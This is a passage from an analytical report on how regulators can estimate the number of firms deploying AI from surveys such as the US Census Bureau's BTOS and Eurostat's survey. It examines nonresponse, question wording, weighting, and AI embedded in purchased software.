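The fall in response from 16% to 10% added little error if the gap between p_R and p_N stayed the same. The error is that gap multiplied by the share of firms that didn't answer. With a six-point gap, it is 5.0 points at a response rate of 16% and 5.4 points at 10%. The fall would matter more if it changed the gap. If non-users were more likely than users to stop answering, for example, the measured use rate would have gone up even if no firm had adopted AI.

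#### Which way the error probably goes

The closest thing to a published test is *Small Business Pulse Survey Phases 1 through 4* (Gutentag and Caldwell 2022), a Census Bureau study of the pandemic survey that BTOS replaced. That survey covered single-location businesses with fewer than 500 employees, and between 18% and 28% of them responded each week. Response rates differed systematically by sector, state and size.

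Many of the groups that answered most often in that survey also use AI heavily. Response rates were high in the information sector and in professional services, which had the highest AI use rates when Bonney and colleagues measured them in 2023–24. They were low in construction, which had one of the lowest AI use rates. Colorado and the District of Columbia were among the places with the highest response rates and the highest AI use. Mississippi was the only state whose average response rate stayed below 20% throughout, and it was one of the two states with the lowest AI use. Larger businesses answered more often, and the largest ones use AI the most. Manufacturing is an exception, with the highest response rate of the main sectors but relatively low AI use.

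NAF1 and NAF2 remove most of these differences between groups. But a Colorado software company is more likely than a Mississippi builder both to answer an online survey and to use AI, perhaps because its staff spend the day at a computer, and such traits probably also vary among Colorado software companies. If so, the firms that answer use more AI than those that don't, and the published rate is too high. The evidence for this is indirect, and the gap may be small, since AI is only one topic in a questionnaire about sales, prices and staffing, and few firms would decide whether to answer because of it.

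Gutentag and Caldwell also recalculated the survey's results with different weights. Adjusting by sector and state instead of sector and size changed the national estimates by at most 0.9 percentage points. Replacing the three employee classes with six payroll classes changed them by at most 0.3 points. This suggests that the choice of adjustment cells makes little difference, but every version assumes that firms that didn't respond resemble those in the same cell that did. The study also looked at changes in revenue, staff and working hours, but a firm's willingness to answer could be related to its AI use without being related to any of these.

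Their main finding was that coverage was a bigger problem than nonresponse. The pandemic survey could only reach businesses whose email addresses the Bureau already had, and these businesses were unusually large. Businesses with 20 or more employees made up 25% of the weighted sample but 9% of the population, and the payroll total estimated from the sample was about 2.75 times the true total. BTOS solved this problem by using a random sample and inviting businesses by post, as its designers Buffington, Foster and Shevlin explain in *Measuring Business Trends and Outlook through a New Survey*. Its sample is much better than the pandemic survey's, but its response rate is less than half as high.

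Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* reports that official studies of nonresponse have found little evidence of bias, and mentions an estimate that bias may not appear until response falls below 30%. BTOS's response rate is so far below 30% that these findings offer it little support. The same article describes researchers who linked a household survey to tax records and found that nonresponse had been biasing its income estimates upwards since 2020. The Census Bureau then issued corrected weights.

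A similar check on BTOS would require data on whether the firms that didn't respond use AI, which tax returns don't show. The Annual Business Survey has asked firms about AI, though, and most of them answered. If a recent edition included an AI question, the Bureau could take the firms that received both surveys and compare AI use between those that answered BTOS and those that didn't. An easier check would be to compare late BTOS answers, which the Bureau receives but doesn't use, with those that arrived on time. If late firms report less AI use, firms that never answer may well use even less.

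### One size class for 25 and 25,000 employees

The nonresponse adjustment doesn't distinguish between firm sizes above 20 employees. A responding firm with 25 employees can therefore represent a nonresponding firm with 25,000 in the same state and sector, even though the larger firm is much more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages, the use rate is 23.8% among firms with 20 to 49 employees, 27.9% at 50 to 99, 33.5% at 100 to 249, and 40.7% at 250 or more.

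Large firms are also overrepresented among BTOS respondents. In Allen's comparison, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 2.2% of respondents before weighting. BTOS doesn't oversample large firms, so they must respond more often than small ones.

This hardly affects the national use rate. For firms with at least 50 employees, applying Willison's rates to the actual mix of firm sizes gives a use rate of 31.9%, while applying them to the mix among respondents gives 32.3%. These firms are 5% of all firms, so the difference adds about 0.02 percentage points to the national rate. Including firms with 20 to 49 employees would make the effect somewhat larger, but still small.

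The effect on E can be much larger. A regulator can avoid mixing firm sizes by using the Bureau's separate rates for each size class, but the top class starts at 250 employees, and most firms in it are far smaller than a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found use rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors, when the overall rate was 18%.

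Suppose a country has 1,000 very large firms, and those that use AI have 200 deployments each. At a use rate of 40.7%, they have 81,400 deployments in total, and at 55% they have 110,000. The difference of 28,600 deployments comes from 143 firms, which are too few to change a national use rate based on 5.8 million businesses.

### Firms that answer "do not know"

About 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents in late 2025 said they didn't know whether their business used AI, according to Allen. The Bureau keeps these firms in the denominator, so they lower the use rate as much as if they had said no. Bonney and colleagues wanted to keep them partly because some firms unsure about their current use expect to use AI within six months. Research based on the Annual Business Survey dropped firms that gave this answer, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the BTOS rates.

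| | "Do not know" kept | Dropped | Counted as users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.0% | About 16% |
| End of 2025 | 18% | About 20% | 28% to 29% |

Dropping these firms amounts to assuming that they use AI as often as the firms that gave a definite answer. They probably use it somewhat more, because they are larger on average. In 2023–24 they averaged 49 employees, compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms that didn't. Those that expected to be using AI within six months averaged 150.

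Their expectations for the next six months support the same conclusion. Only 3% of the firms that were unsure about their current use expected to use AI, but 74% were unsure about the future too. Of those that gave a definite forecast, about 12% expected to use AI, compared with 8.6% of all firms with a definite forecast. So the true rate is probably a little above the rate in the "dropped" column and well below the rate in the last one. For instance, if 30% of the unsure firms were using AI at the end of 2025, the overall rate would have been about 21%.

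These answers are a bigger problem for an estimate of deployments than for the use rate, because the firms that give them tend to be large. In 2023–24, 8% of firms didn't know about either their present or their future use, but they had 19% of all employees. A regulator who treats them as non-users may leave out some of the firms with the most AI systems.

The "do not know" answers probably arise because the survey has a single contact per company. When the Bureau tested the questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and weren't familiar with their company's technical plans, and the tests suggested that such people would choose "do not know". A respondent who is unaware that purchased software contains AI would more likely answer "no", so the "do not know" group doesn't include most of the companies that use embedded AI unknowingly.

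### Businesses the survey leaves out

The BTOS measures the AI use rate only for businesses in its sampling frame. Multiplying that rate by a count that includes other organisations means assuming that they use AI at the same rate.

Public administration is the most important gap for a regulator. The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include systems for policing, border control, courts and deciding who gets public benefits, and government bodies run most of these. Bonney and colleagues describe the target population as private employers, so state universities and county hospitals would also be missing, along with any AI they use to score exams or treat patients. The survey also excludes the US Postal Service and the central bank.

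The other excluded industries have fewer regulated uses, though any of them could matter under a broad law. Farms use driverless machinery, and railways use safety systems whose failure could kill people. The survey also excludes funds and trusts, including pension and health-benefit funds, some of which may use AI to decide claims. It excludes the entire industry code that covers religious organisations, charitable foundations, trade unions and advocacy groups. All these organisations hire people, so a law on hiring tools would apply to them too. If one of the 500 employers using the CV tool were a large farm or a diocese, its deployment would count towards E, but BTOS could not detect it.

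The survey also excludes businesses without employees, which far outnumber employers in the United States. A law on hiring would affect few of them, but a self-employed landlord who uses AI to screen tenants, or a doctor practising alone with an AI diagnostic tool, could be using a regulated system. The nearest available substitute for their AI use rate is the BTOS rate for firms with one to four employees, but there is no good evidence on how closely the two match.

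The BTOS misses businesses founded after its sampling frame was built. Buffington and colleagues point out that the survey accounts for businesses opening and closing only when the Bureau draws a new sample. A firm founded in January 2024, for example, couldn't have been in the sample that the Bureau used until July 2026. Missing these firms probably makes the use rate too low, because young firms are more likely to use AI. In 2023–24 the rate was 7.1% in the youngest age group and 2.8% in the oldest. If one firm in ten were too new for the frame, and 25% of these firms used AI compared with 18% of the rest, the true rate would be 18.7%. Some of the missing firms may also develop AI systems, so a regulator using the survey to find providers could miss some of the newest ones.

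The state rates also exclude companies with locations in more than one state, and the sector rates exclude companies that operate in several sectors, because the Bureau has no good way to divide a company's single answer among states or sectors. An authority enforcing a law like Colorado's would want the Colorado rate, but that rate excludes the national retailers, banks and hospital chains that operate there. Multiplying it by the number of all companies with staff in Colorado would apply the use rate of local firms to the big chains.

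## How much does the rate change with the wording, the respondent and the weighting?

The measured rate of AI use depends on how the question is worded, who answers it and how the answers are weighted, even if the sample represents all businesses perfectly. In the last quarter of 2025, published rates of AI use in US workplaces ranged from about 10% to 78%. Sampling error explains very little of that range. A regulator therefore has to know which of these rates to use in the formula for E.

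### The new question of November 2025

Until October 2025, BTOS asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. On 17 November, the Census Bureau changed this to "in any of its business functions" and kept the examples of AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The use rate rose from about 10% to about 17%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). With 5.8 million employer businesses, that added about 400,000 firms to the estimated number of AI users.

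The U.S. Census Bureau says the original question was about production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the expense-software company Ramp, quotes an explanation of the change that lists other important uses the old wording left out, including hiring, project management, accounting, research, and AI tools built into other software.

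The change in wording matters most for hiring. An employer using the CV tool could truthfully have answered "no" to the old question, because choosing staff isn't producing goods or services. Ramp expects critics to object that the new wording counts "weaker" uses of AI. That objection may be fair in a study of productivity, but it matters little to a regulator. AI that rejects job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act even though it is a back-office use, and a shop that uses AI to produce the greeting cards it sells needs no supervision.

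The change also had a cost. A Census economist told Ramp's author that it would end the Bureau's ability to track growth since 2023.

#### How good the comparison is

Different businesses answered the two versions of the question at different times, with a federal shutdown in between. According to The Census Project's *November 2025 Census Project Update* (2025), the shutdown lasted 43 days and the Bureau maintained only limited operations throughout. The Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording properly by giving each version to a random half of the same panel.

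AI use probably grew during those six weeks, but not by seven points. Allen found that the rate under the old question rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or an average of less than half a point every six weeks. Even growth three times as fast would explain only about 1.4 points of the jump.

On the same day, the Bureau also began its second AI supplement, a set of more detailed questions that could have reminded respondents of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. But the rate didn't fall back after the supplement ended in February 2026. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. Most of the jump therefore seems to come from the wording.

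The effect varied widely between groups of firms. The sector rates below are calculated from the increases that Allen reports, and the rates for large firms are approximate readings from Willison.

| Group | Old question | New question | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 2.6 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 12% | 30% | 2.5 |

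We would expect this pattern from a change in wording. The old question already covered a consultant who uses AI to write a report for a client, because that is producing a service. A factory that uses AI only in its accounts department could say "yes" only to the new question, and large firms have more departments of this kind. A regulator therefore can't convert older BTOS data by multiplying every rate by 1.7, because the results for manufacturers and large firms would be much too low.

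### Why Europe's question predicts a higher rate

Eurostat's survey, which covers 32 countries, lists eight AI technologies, including image recognition and machine learning. A firm that uses at least one counts as an AI user, whatever the purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and 21% in production. A firm can give several purposes.

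The St. Louis Fed economists found that, across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. They applied this relationship to the United States, where about 7% of firms reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used it for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. The share reported in response to the new BTOS question was half that estimate.

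The mismatch is larger when the dates match. By October 2025 the US production rate had reached 10%, and from that base the predicted rate is 45.4%, compared with the 17% that BTOS measured a few weeks later. (Multiplying 10% by five would give 50%, so the prediction evidently doesn't come from a fixed ratio.)

One of the two explanations the economists consider for the gap is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but they found that leaving these firms out of BTOS makes little difference. Firm size also can't be the main cause, judging by Willison's averages. Even among US firms with 250 or more employees, the rate had reached only 40.7% by early October 2026, and no size class had reached the rate predicted for all firms a year earlier.

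Their other explanation is that one general question with a few examples brings fewer uses to mind than a list of eight technologies. They point out that the two BTOS supplements, which asked about more technologies or more business functions, found higher rates. The published results of the later supplement suggest a modest effect. The supplement asked about 15 business functions, yet the main rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is 18%. The supplement's question about workers' tasks gives 23%. Neither question lists technologies as Eurostat's does, so a list like Eurostat's could have a larger effect, but that effect would have to be very large to bring the rate to 45%.

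The prediction may also be too high. Eurostat's respondents choose production from a list of purposes, so a firm that uses AI only for marketing can say so. The old BTOS question offered no alternative to production, and some firms may have counted marketing as "producing goods or services". The US figures are consistent with this. The old rate was 59% of the new one, while 21% of European AI users report using AI in production. If the old US rate of 10% already included many uses that Eurostat would classify elsewhere, the European relationship does not apply to it.

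Both explanations could be partly right, and the data can't separate them. Giving Eurostat's list to a random part of a BTOS panel would be a test. Until someone does this, a European authority should use Eurostat's rate with European business counts, rather than an adjusted BTOS rate.

### Counting firms and counting employees

The 18% figure is firm-weighted, so every firm counts equally. An employment-weighted rate is the share of employees who work at firms that use AI. Several surveys from late 2025 and early 2026 show how much the rate changes with the weighting and the choice of respondent.

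| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | One contact per firm | Firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| BTOS, employment-weighted | One contact per firm | Employees at those firms | 32% |
| BTOS supplement | One contact per firm | Firms whose workers use AI for tasks | 23% |
| BTOS supplement, employment-weighted | One contact per firm | Employees at those firms | 41% |
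| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, equal-weighted | Executives | Firms in the sample using AI | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | Executives | Employees at firms using AI | 78% |

The two figures of 41% agree only by coincidence. The BTOS figure includes every employee of a firm in which some workers use AI, while the household survey figure includes only people who use generative AI themselves.

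Allen's comparison of firm sizes shows why the weighting matters so much:

| Employees per firm | Share of US firms | Share of BTOS respondents | Share of US employment | Share of executive-survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 89.6% | 26.6% | 38.2% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 2.2% | 56.2% | 27.4% |

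If every firm in the bottom row changed its answer from "no" to "yes", the firm-weighted rate would rise by 0.9 points and the employment-weighted rate by 56.2 points. Large firms also use AI more, so the employment-weighted rate is higher than the firm-weighted rate.

To count deployers, a regulator needs the firm-weighted rate, because each firm is one potential deployer whatever its size. Multiplying 5.8 million businesses by 18% gives about 1.04 million businesses that use AI. Using 32% instead would give 1.86 million, which is over 800,000 too many, because 32% is a share of employees rather than businesses.

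The employment-weighted rate is the better starting point for a law that protects workers, such as one on AI that allocates shifts or monitors performance. It measures the share of employees whose employer uses AI, though many of them may never encounter the system. The rate is a weaker guide to effects on people outside the firm. A lender with 60 staff can score a million loan applications, and a CV-screening tool mostly harms applicants who never become employees.

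Neither rate is weighted by deployments. If deployments were proportional to staff, a regulator could estimate their number by multiplying total employees by the employment-weighted rate and by the number of deployments per employee at firms that use AI. No survey in the table tests that assumption, but a regulator can avoid it by using a firm-weighted rate for each size class.

### Why executives report so much more

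Weighting BTOS by employment raises its rate from 18% to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 points are the difference between two employment-weighted rates that are both supposed to describe US firms.

Allen suggests that the surveys differ mainly because of how they sample and what they count. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of executives, includes many more large firms. Its equal-weighted rate can be used to check how much this matters. Willison's October 2026 rates give about 23% when applied to the actual mix of US firms and about 30% when applied to the mix in the executive survey. The executive survey found 69%, almost a year earlier.

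Most of the difference must come from something other than firm size. The executive survey's firms with 250 or more employees may be unusually large even for that broad class, but if all of them used AI and the smaller firms used it at Willison's rates, the overall rate would be only 47%.

One possible reason the two surveys' rates differ is the wording of the question. The executive survey names seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data processing, text generation and "other". Counting only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lowers its equal-weighted rate from 69.4% to 46.4%. That is still far above the BTOS rate, even though the BTOS question covers all kinds of AI.

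Surveys also differ in who answers them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and also found that 69% of firms use AI. According to Allen, they argue that executives are best placed to know. The high rate therefore isn't limited to one group of about 1,000 American executives. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because Bloom and Davis, who helped develop the Atlanta survey, worked on both.

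Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate their firms' use of AI. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as a way of making their firms more efficient. When chatbots were new and companies worried about security, leaders may have felt pressure to deny using them. Allen calls for more research on whether this bias is large enough to matter, so there is no basis for subtracting a fixed number of points from the reported rate.

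Some of the AI use that executives report is slight. More than two thirds of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues regularly use AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten report that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. An executive may therefore answer "yes" when the firm does little more with AI than draft emails with a chatbot.

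Even light use can cause a reportable incident. An employer that runs the CV tool for an hour a week could reject hundreds of applicants. Excluding firms that rarely use AI would remove such deployments from E along with the harmless ones. It's better to count all use in p and then use s, the share that the law covers, to exclude the emails.

### What workers' answers reveal

The household survey suggests that BTOS understates AI use. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but according to BTOS, firms that use AI employ only 32% of employees. Even if every one of those employees used generative AI, another 9% of the workforce would have to be using it at firms that BTOS doesn't count as users. If, more realistically, half of them used it, that share would rise to 25% of the workforce.

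The surveys cover somewhat different populations, since BTOS leaves out government and the household survey is meant to represent the whole country. The length of the period doesn't explain the gap. In the household survey, 35.2% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, which is still more than the 32% from BTOS, even though BTOS covers two weeks and every kind of AI.

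Employees using AI without their employer's knowledge could explain some of the differences between surveys. Allen doubts that this "shadow AI" is still a major reason, because so many executives report that their firms use AI. But the person who fills in the BTOS questionnaire may not be an executive who knows about the AI use. Large firms that answer "do not know" also lower an employment-weighted rate more than a rate that counts every firm equally.

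Some BTOS respondents also distinguish between the business using AI and its staff using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI in some firms that haven't adopted it, and the reverse in others. Since 23% of firms have workers who use AI for tasks and 18% use it in a business function, at least 5% of firms must have workers who use AI but no business function that does. The most common task is writing or editing, which many managers might not count as the business using AI.

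The distinction matters for E if a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. The firm could well answer "no" to the BTOS, even though the applicants face much the same risk as with the CV tool. Whether the recruiter's employer becomes a deployer depends on how the law treats use that the employer hasn't approved. A regulator could use a rate of 18% if unapproved use doesn't count, and test rates of at least 23% if it does.

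Allen suggests another reason for under-reporting. The original BTOS question was meant to capture significant use, and respondents who remembered it may have kept leaving out minor uses after the question changed. This would explain part of the gap with the executive survey, which had no earlier version of its AI question.

He concludes that BTOS is the best source for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the household survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the executive survey for an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work. This division is sensible and supports using BTOS for p, but the workers' answers suggest that p may be too low, particularly for large firms.

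### The latest rate

The newest BTOS figures come from a reworded question. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. The Bureau changed its question to match in October and added a note that "Super Intelligence" was formerly called AI.

The Bureau also replaced its examples of technologies, such as machine learning, with examples of uses, such as marketing, coding, customer service and forecasting. The new examples don't include hiring. Concrete examples might lead more firms to recognise that they use AI, but the unfamiliar name might confuse others, so the effects could partly cancel out.

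The last round for which Willison had data used the old name and covered 21 September to 4 October. The national rate in that round was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. The 25.0% that Lichtenberg reported in December, citing Goldman Sachs, is therefore plausible, and the new name doesn't seem to have caused a sudden change.

It also fits the Census Bureau's May release. The Bureau put the rate at 19.8% in the round ending on 3 May and reported that 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Lichtenberg writes that use is now 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. That implies a prediction of 22.7%, which is within the Bureau's range.

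BTOS asks whether a business will be using AI during the next six months, and 28.2% expect to be. That figure includes firms that already use AI and plan to continue, so it implies an increase of about three points. In his article, he writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use AI, which could mislead a regulator into planning for a total of 53%.

The share of firms answering "do not know" also rose, from 10–11% in late 2025 to 13.9% after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If it did, and the additional unsure firms are as likely to use AI as those that gave a definite answer, the renaming lowered the published rate by about one percentage point.

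A larger uncertainty is how much of the growth during 2026 reflects new adoption. The rate rose by 2.5 points from November 2025, when the broader question was first used, to early May, and by another 4.8 points in the next five months. The Bureau switched to a new yearly sample during 2026, and many of the firms in it may never have seen the old, narrower question. If Allen is right that the old question influenced later answers, the new sample could have raised the rate even without any new adoption. Willison's averages show a steady rise, but averaging six rounds would hide a small jump. The Bureau could check by comparing the last six rounds from the old sample with the first six from the new one, after allowing for the trend.

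### Proposed changes to the questions

The Bureau has also proposed repeating the AI supplement with minor changes, moving AI questions into the survey's regular content, and adding a regular question about business uncertainty. It is seeking comments on these proposals through a Federal Register notice, summarised in *Census Bureau seeks public input on expanded business survey*. It has tested the supplement changes and the uncertainty question in interviews with respondents, and needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal surveys.

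How much this would help estimate E depends on which AI questions become regular. The 2025–26 supplement asked separately about human resources, finance and customer service. If BTOS asked about human resources all year, a regulator could track the share of firms using AI in the department that would use the CV tool, instead of a rate that also includes marketing. That share would still cover payroll and training as well as hiring. Further changes to the questions would also break the series again unless the Bureau asked the old and new versions side by side for a few rounds.

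## Do firms report AI that comes inside software they buy?

Many firms get AI without choosing to buy it, because a vendor adds it to software, equipment or a service they use for another purpose. A survey that asks one person whether the business uses AI will miss some of this embedded AI. The BTOS rate is probably too low for a regulator whose law covers such systems, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a measured rate of 18% could mean a true rate of 17% or 36%.

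### Three ways to miss it

Suppose a small firm's accounting software flags unusual invoices. The owner knows that the feature relies on machine learning but thinks of the program as bookkeeping software, so she answers "no" when a survey asks whether the firm uses AI. When the Census Bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, the most common difficulty was deciding what qualifies as AI, according to Bonney and colleagues. The Bureau therefore linked each AI question to a definition. The definition in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the questionnaire for the 2025–26 AI supplement, covers software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, including predictive analytics and decision-making systems. The invoice feature would therefore count, but an owner who is sure of her answer has little reason to look up the definition.

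In a larger firm, the respondent may not know about a system that a colleague uses every day. Suppose the CV tool comes as part of a hiring platform. The recruiter knows that it ranks applicants, but the Bureau's email goes to the finance manager, who has never opened the platform. He may answer "do not know", or he may confidently answer "no", a mistake that a phone call to the recruiter would correct.

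Sometimes nobody in a firm knows whether the software it buys uses AI. An online shop might pay its bank for a service that gives each order a fraud score and recommends accepting or refusing it. The shop's staff can't tell whether a trained model or a list of fixed rules produced the score and recommendation. Rewording the survey question or asking a better-placed employee wouldn't help, because only the bank knows.

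The shop's "no" may be correct. If the bank runs the model and sells the results, the bank is arguably the deployer, and counting every shop that buys scores would inflate the number of deployments. But if the shop runs the bank's software on its own orders, the shop is the deployer. A regulator has to decide who counts as the deployer before it can call the shop's answer an error.

### Signs that firms leave it out

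In 2024, Bonney and colleagues warned that firms relying on AI in other companies' systems or services may be "unknowing users of AI", whom the BTOS estimates may not include. The estimates may also miss firms that use AI incidentally and don't think it worth reporting. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about surveys of workers, who may not realise that their specialised software contains AI. Both warnings are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how many users the surveys miss.

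The Census Bureau looked into the problem when it prepared the 2025–26 supplement. Its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) reports that two rounds of test interviews finished on 20 June 2025. The final supplement covered business functions beyond production. The old question had left out uses such as hiring, accounting and AI tools built into other software, so the Bureau had reason to think that businesses were using AI in these ways and truthfully answering "no".

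In the script for these interviews, the Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), interviewees first answered a draft question about whether employees had used AI for any work-related tasks. Those who answered "no" or "do not know" then read a question that named products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and the interviewer asked whether it changed their answer. The interviewer also asked whether someone else at the company would have been better able to answer, and what that person's job title was.

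The Bureau doesn't appear to have published how often interviewees changed their answers or named a colleague better placed to respond. Test interviews also involve too few firms to estimate a national error rate, though they can show that a mistake happens and help improve the question.

The draft questionnaire had a single list of business functions, from which respondents would select all that applied. The final version asks for a separate "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each of 15 functions. This is an improvement, because a finance manager who has to give an answer for human resources is more likely to remember the hiring platform, or at least to realise that he doesn't know. But the regular BTOS rate comes from the general question, which respondents answer before the ones about functions, and the Bureau asked about functions only during the supplement.

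The supplement's results fit the idea that respondents mainly report AI they can see. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52% of firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, while distribution, production and sourcing are among the functions where it is least common. Writing or editing is the most common use of generative AI in workers' tasks, at 85%. Someone who writes with a chatbot has to open it and type, whereas software that forecasts stock or plans delivery routes can use AI in the background. But the results would also look like this if firms had adopted chatbots first and had little AI in their warehouses.

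The first supplement contained a similar hint. The most common reason firms gave for not planning to use AI was that it didn't apply to their business. A plumber could reasonably say this and still use accounting software that flags unusual invoices.

### Asking how a firm got its AI

The 2025–26 supplement does not ask firms where their AI came from, which would be a direct way to find embedded AI. It asks whether AI has taken over operations that existing software or equipment used to perform, and what changes the business made to use AI. The listed changes include buying specialised software and using vendors or consultants to install AI. If the CV-ranking feature arrived in a routine update to a platform the employer already had, the employer might have made none of these changes, and would then tick the same box as a firm whose staff had started using a free chatbot.

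Eurostat's survey lets firms report AI that comes inside software they buy. In Luxembourg's version, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), firms that use AI can select several ways of acquiring it: developing it themselves, modifying commercial or open-source software, hiring outside providers, or buying a ready-to-use commercial system. The last option explicitly includes AI that was "already incorporated in a purchased item or system".

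The Luxembourg survey's instructions also do more to direct the form to someone who knows the firm's software. It is meant for the IT manager or a senior colleague in that department, who is advised to consult other departments where necessary. People whose responsibilities are only in accounting are not supposed to complete it. Answering is compulsory, with fines of €251 to €2,500 for refusing, answering late or deliberately giving inaccurate information.

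But a firm is asked how it acquired AI only if it has already reported using at least one of eight AI technologies. An owner who doesn't count her accounting software as AI, or a shop that doesn't know how its fraud scores are made, won't get the question unless they report other AI. The answers therefore show where recognised AI came from, but not how much AI went unrecognised. They also group a chatbot that a firm bought deliberately with a feature that came inside its payroll system.

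According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), 53% of EU firms that used AI in 2021 had bought ready-to-use commercial systems, the most common source. 38% used systems that outside providers had developed or modified, and the two groups overlap because firms could give several answers. Large firms relied on outside providers more often than small ones (53% versus 34%). The information and communication sector was the exception, with 55% of its AI users developing their own systems.

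The 2021 survey covered 148,000 of the EU's 1.5 million enterprises with at least ten employees and self-employed people in the industries it includes. In that year, 8% of enterprises used AI. The rate had risen to 19.95% by 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025), so the 53% describes a much smaller group of users from before ChatGPT. EU manufacturers showed a similar pattern in 2024, when about 6% used off-the-shelf commercial AI and fewer than 2% developed AI in-house, according to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, which is based on Eurostat data.

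These figures show that firms recognise at least some of the AI they buy. The unrecognised part could still be large, because buying is the main way firms get AI and bought AI is the easiest kind to overlook. A European regulator can't use these figures to estimate how many firms have bought a CV tool. In 2021, Eurostat reported separately that 8% of AI users, or about 0.6% of all enterprises, used AI for human resources or recruiting. But the 2025 Luxembourg questionnaire includes applicant screening as one example in a broad category for business administration and management.

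A better question might not mention AI. An employer may not know whether its recruitment platform uses machine learning, but the recruiter knows whether it ranks applicants. The Luxembourg questionnaire already includes questions like this about some products, such as software for managing customer relationships and analysing business data. A regulator could ask firms which of their decisions involve software that scores, ranks or recommends options, and then ask the vendors how those features work.

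### Comparing the answers with other evidence

Surveys of workers offer one way to check the answers that one person gives for a firm. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses Danish surveys of firms and individuals. The 2024 round had 1,907 responses from firms with at least five employees and 1,648 from people of working age. Workers' reports of AI use closely matched those of firms, and awareness of AI at work was concentrated among managers and highly skilled staff. Pulito and colleagues conclude that this supports asking managers about their firms' AI use.

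The Danish result is evidence that there aren't many firms where colleagues know about AI and the respondent doesn't. If such firms were common, workers should have reported much more AI use than firms did. The evidence is weaker for the BTOS, whose contact may be an accountant rather than a manager who works with the technology. The Danish comparison also can't detect cases like the fraud score, because neither workers nor firms will report a system that nobody in the firm recognises as AI.

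The same limitation applies to *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), which compares workers' reports with Eurostat's adoption rates for firms. It uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024, 12% of whom used generative AI for their job. Generative AI is also the kind of AI that people are most likely to notice, so agreement between workers and firms about it wouldn't show that either group recognises an AI feature in accounting software.

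Comparing survey rates can also give a misleading estimate of the share of AI users a survey detects. In finance, about 30% of firms reported using AI in the BTOS in late 2025, while 63% of workers reported using it for their job in the household survey, according to TechInformed. The ratio of these rates is 48%, but it could be well below 100% even if every firm had answered correctly, because a few large banks could employ most of the workers who use AI.

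Records of what software does, known as telemetry, don't depend on self-reports, but most telemetry on AI records deliberate use. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant, for example, counts someone as an active user if they have performed at least one intentional action in the past 28 days (Young 2026, *Adoption Telemetry*). A measure like this would miss the accounting program's AI, which flags invoices without anyone having to do anything. Young proposes using telemetry to track how far AI has changed the way groups of employees work, but he has tested the method only on simulated data and describes his thresholds as unvalidated.

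An inventory of a firm's software would be a better check on embedded AI, but it would have to show which features of each program use AI and whether the firm has switched them on. The shop's fraud score might still be missing, because the shop buys it as a service from its bank. A complete check would also need the firm's contracts and answers from its suppliers.

### Reasons not to raise the rate

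The BTOS may already capture most of the AI that matters. Bonney and colleagues argue that its statistics reflect more direct and significant use, and that this is the use worth tracking. Surveys with broader coverage tend to include a lot of slight use. The European Central Bank found that 70% of the firms it surveyed used AI but only 7% of euro-area firms used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered 'Intensive' AI Users*. Young cites workplace monitoring data in which 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes in a 40-hour week.

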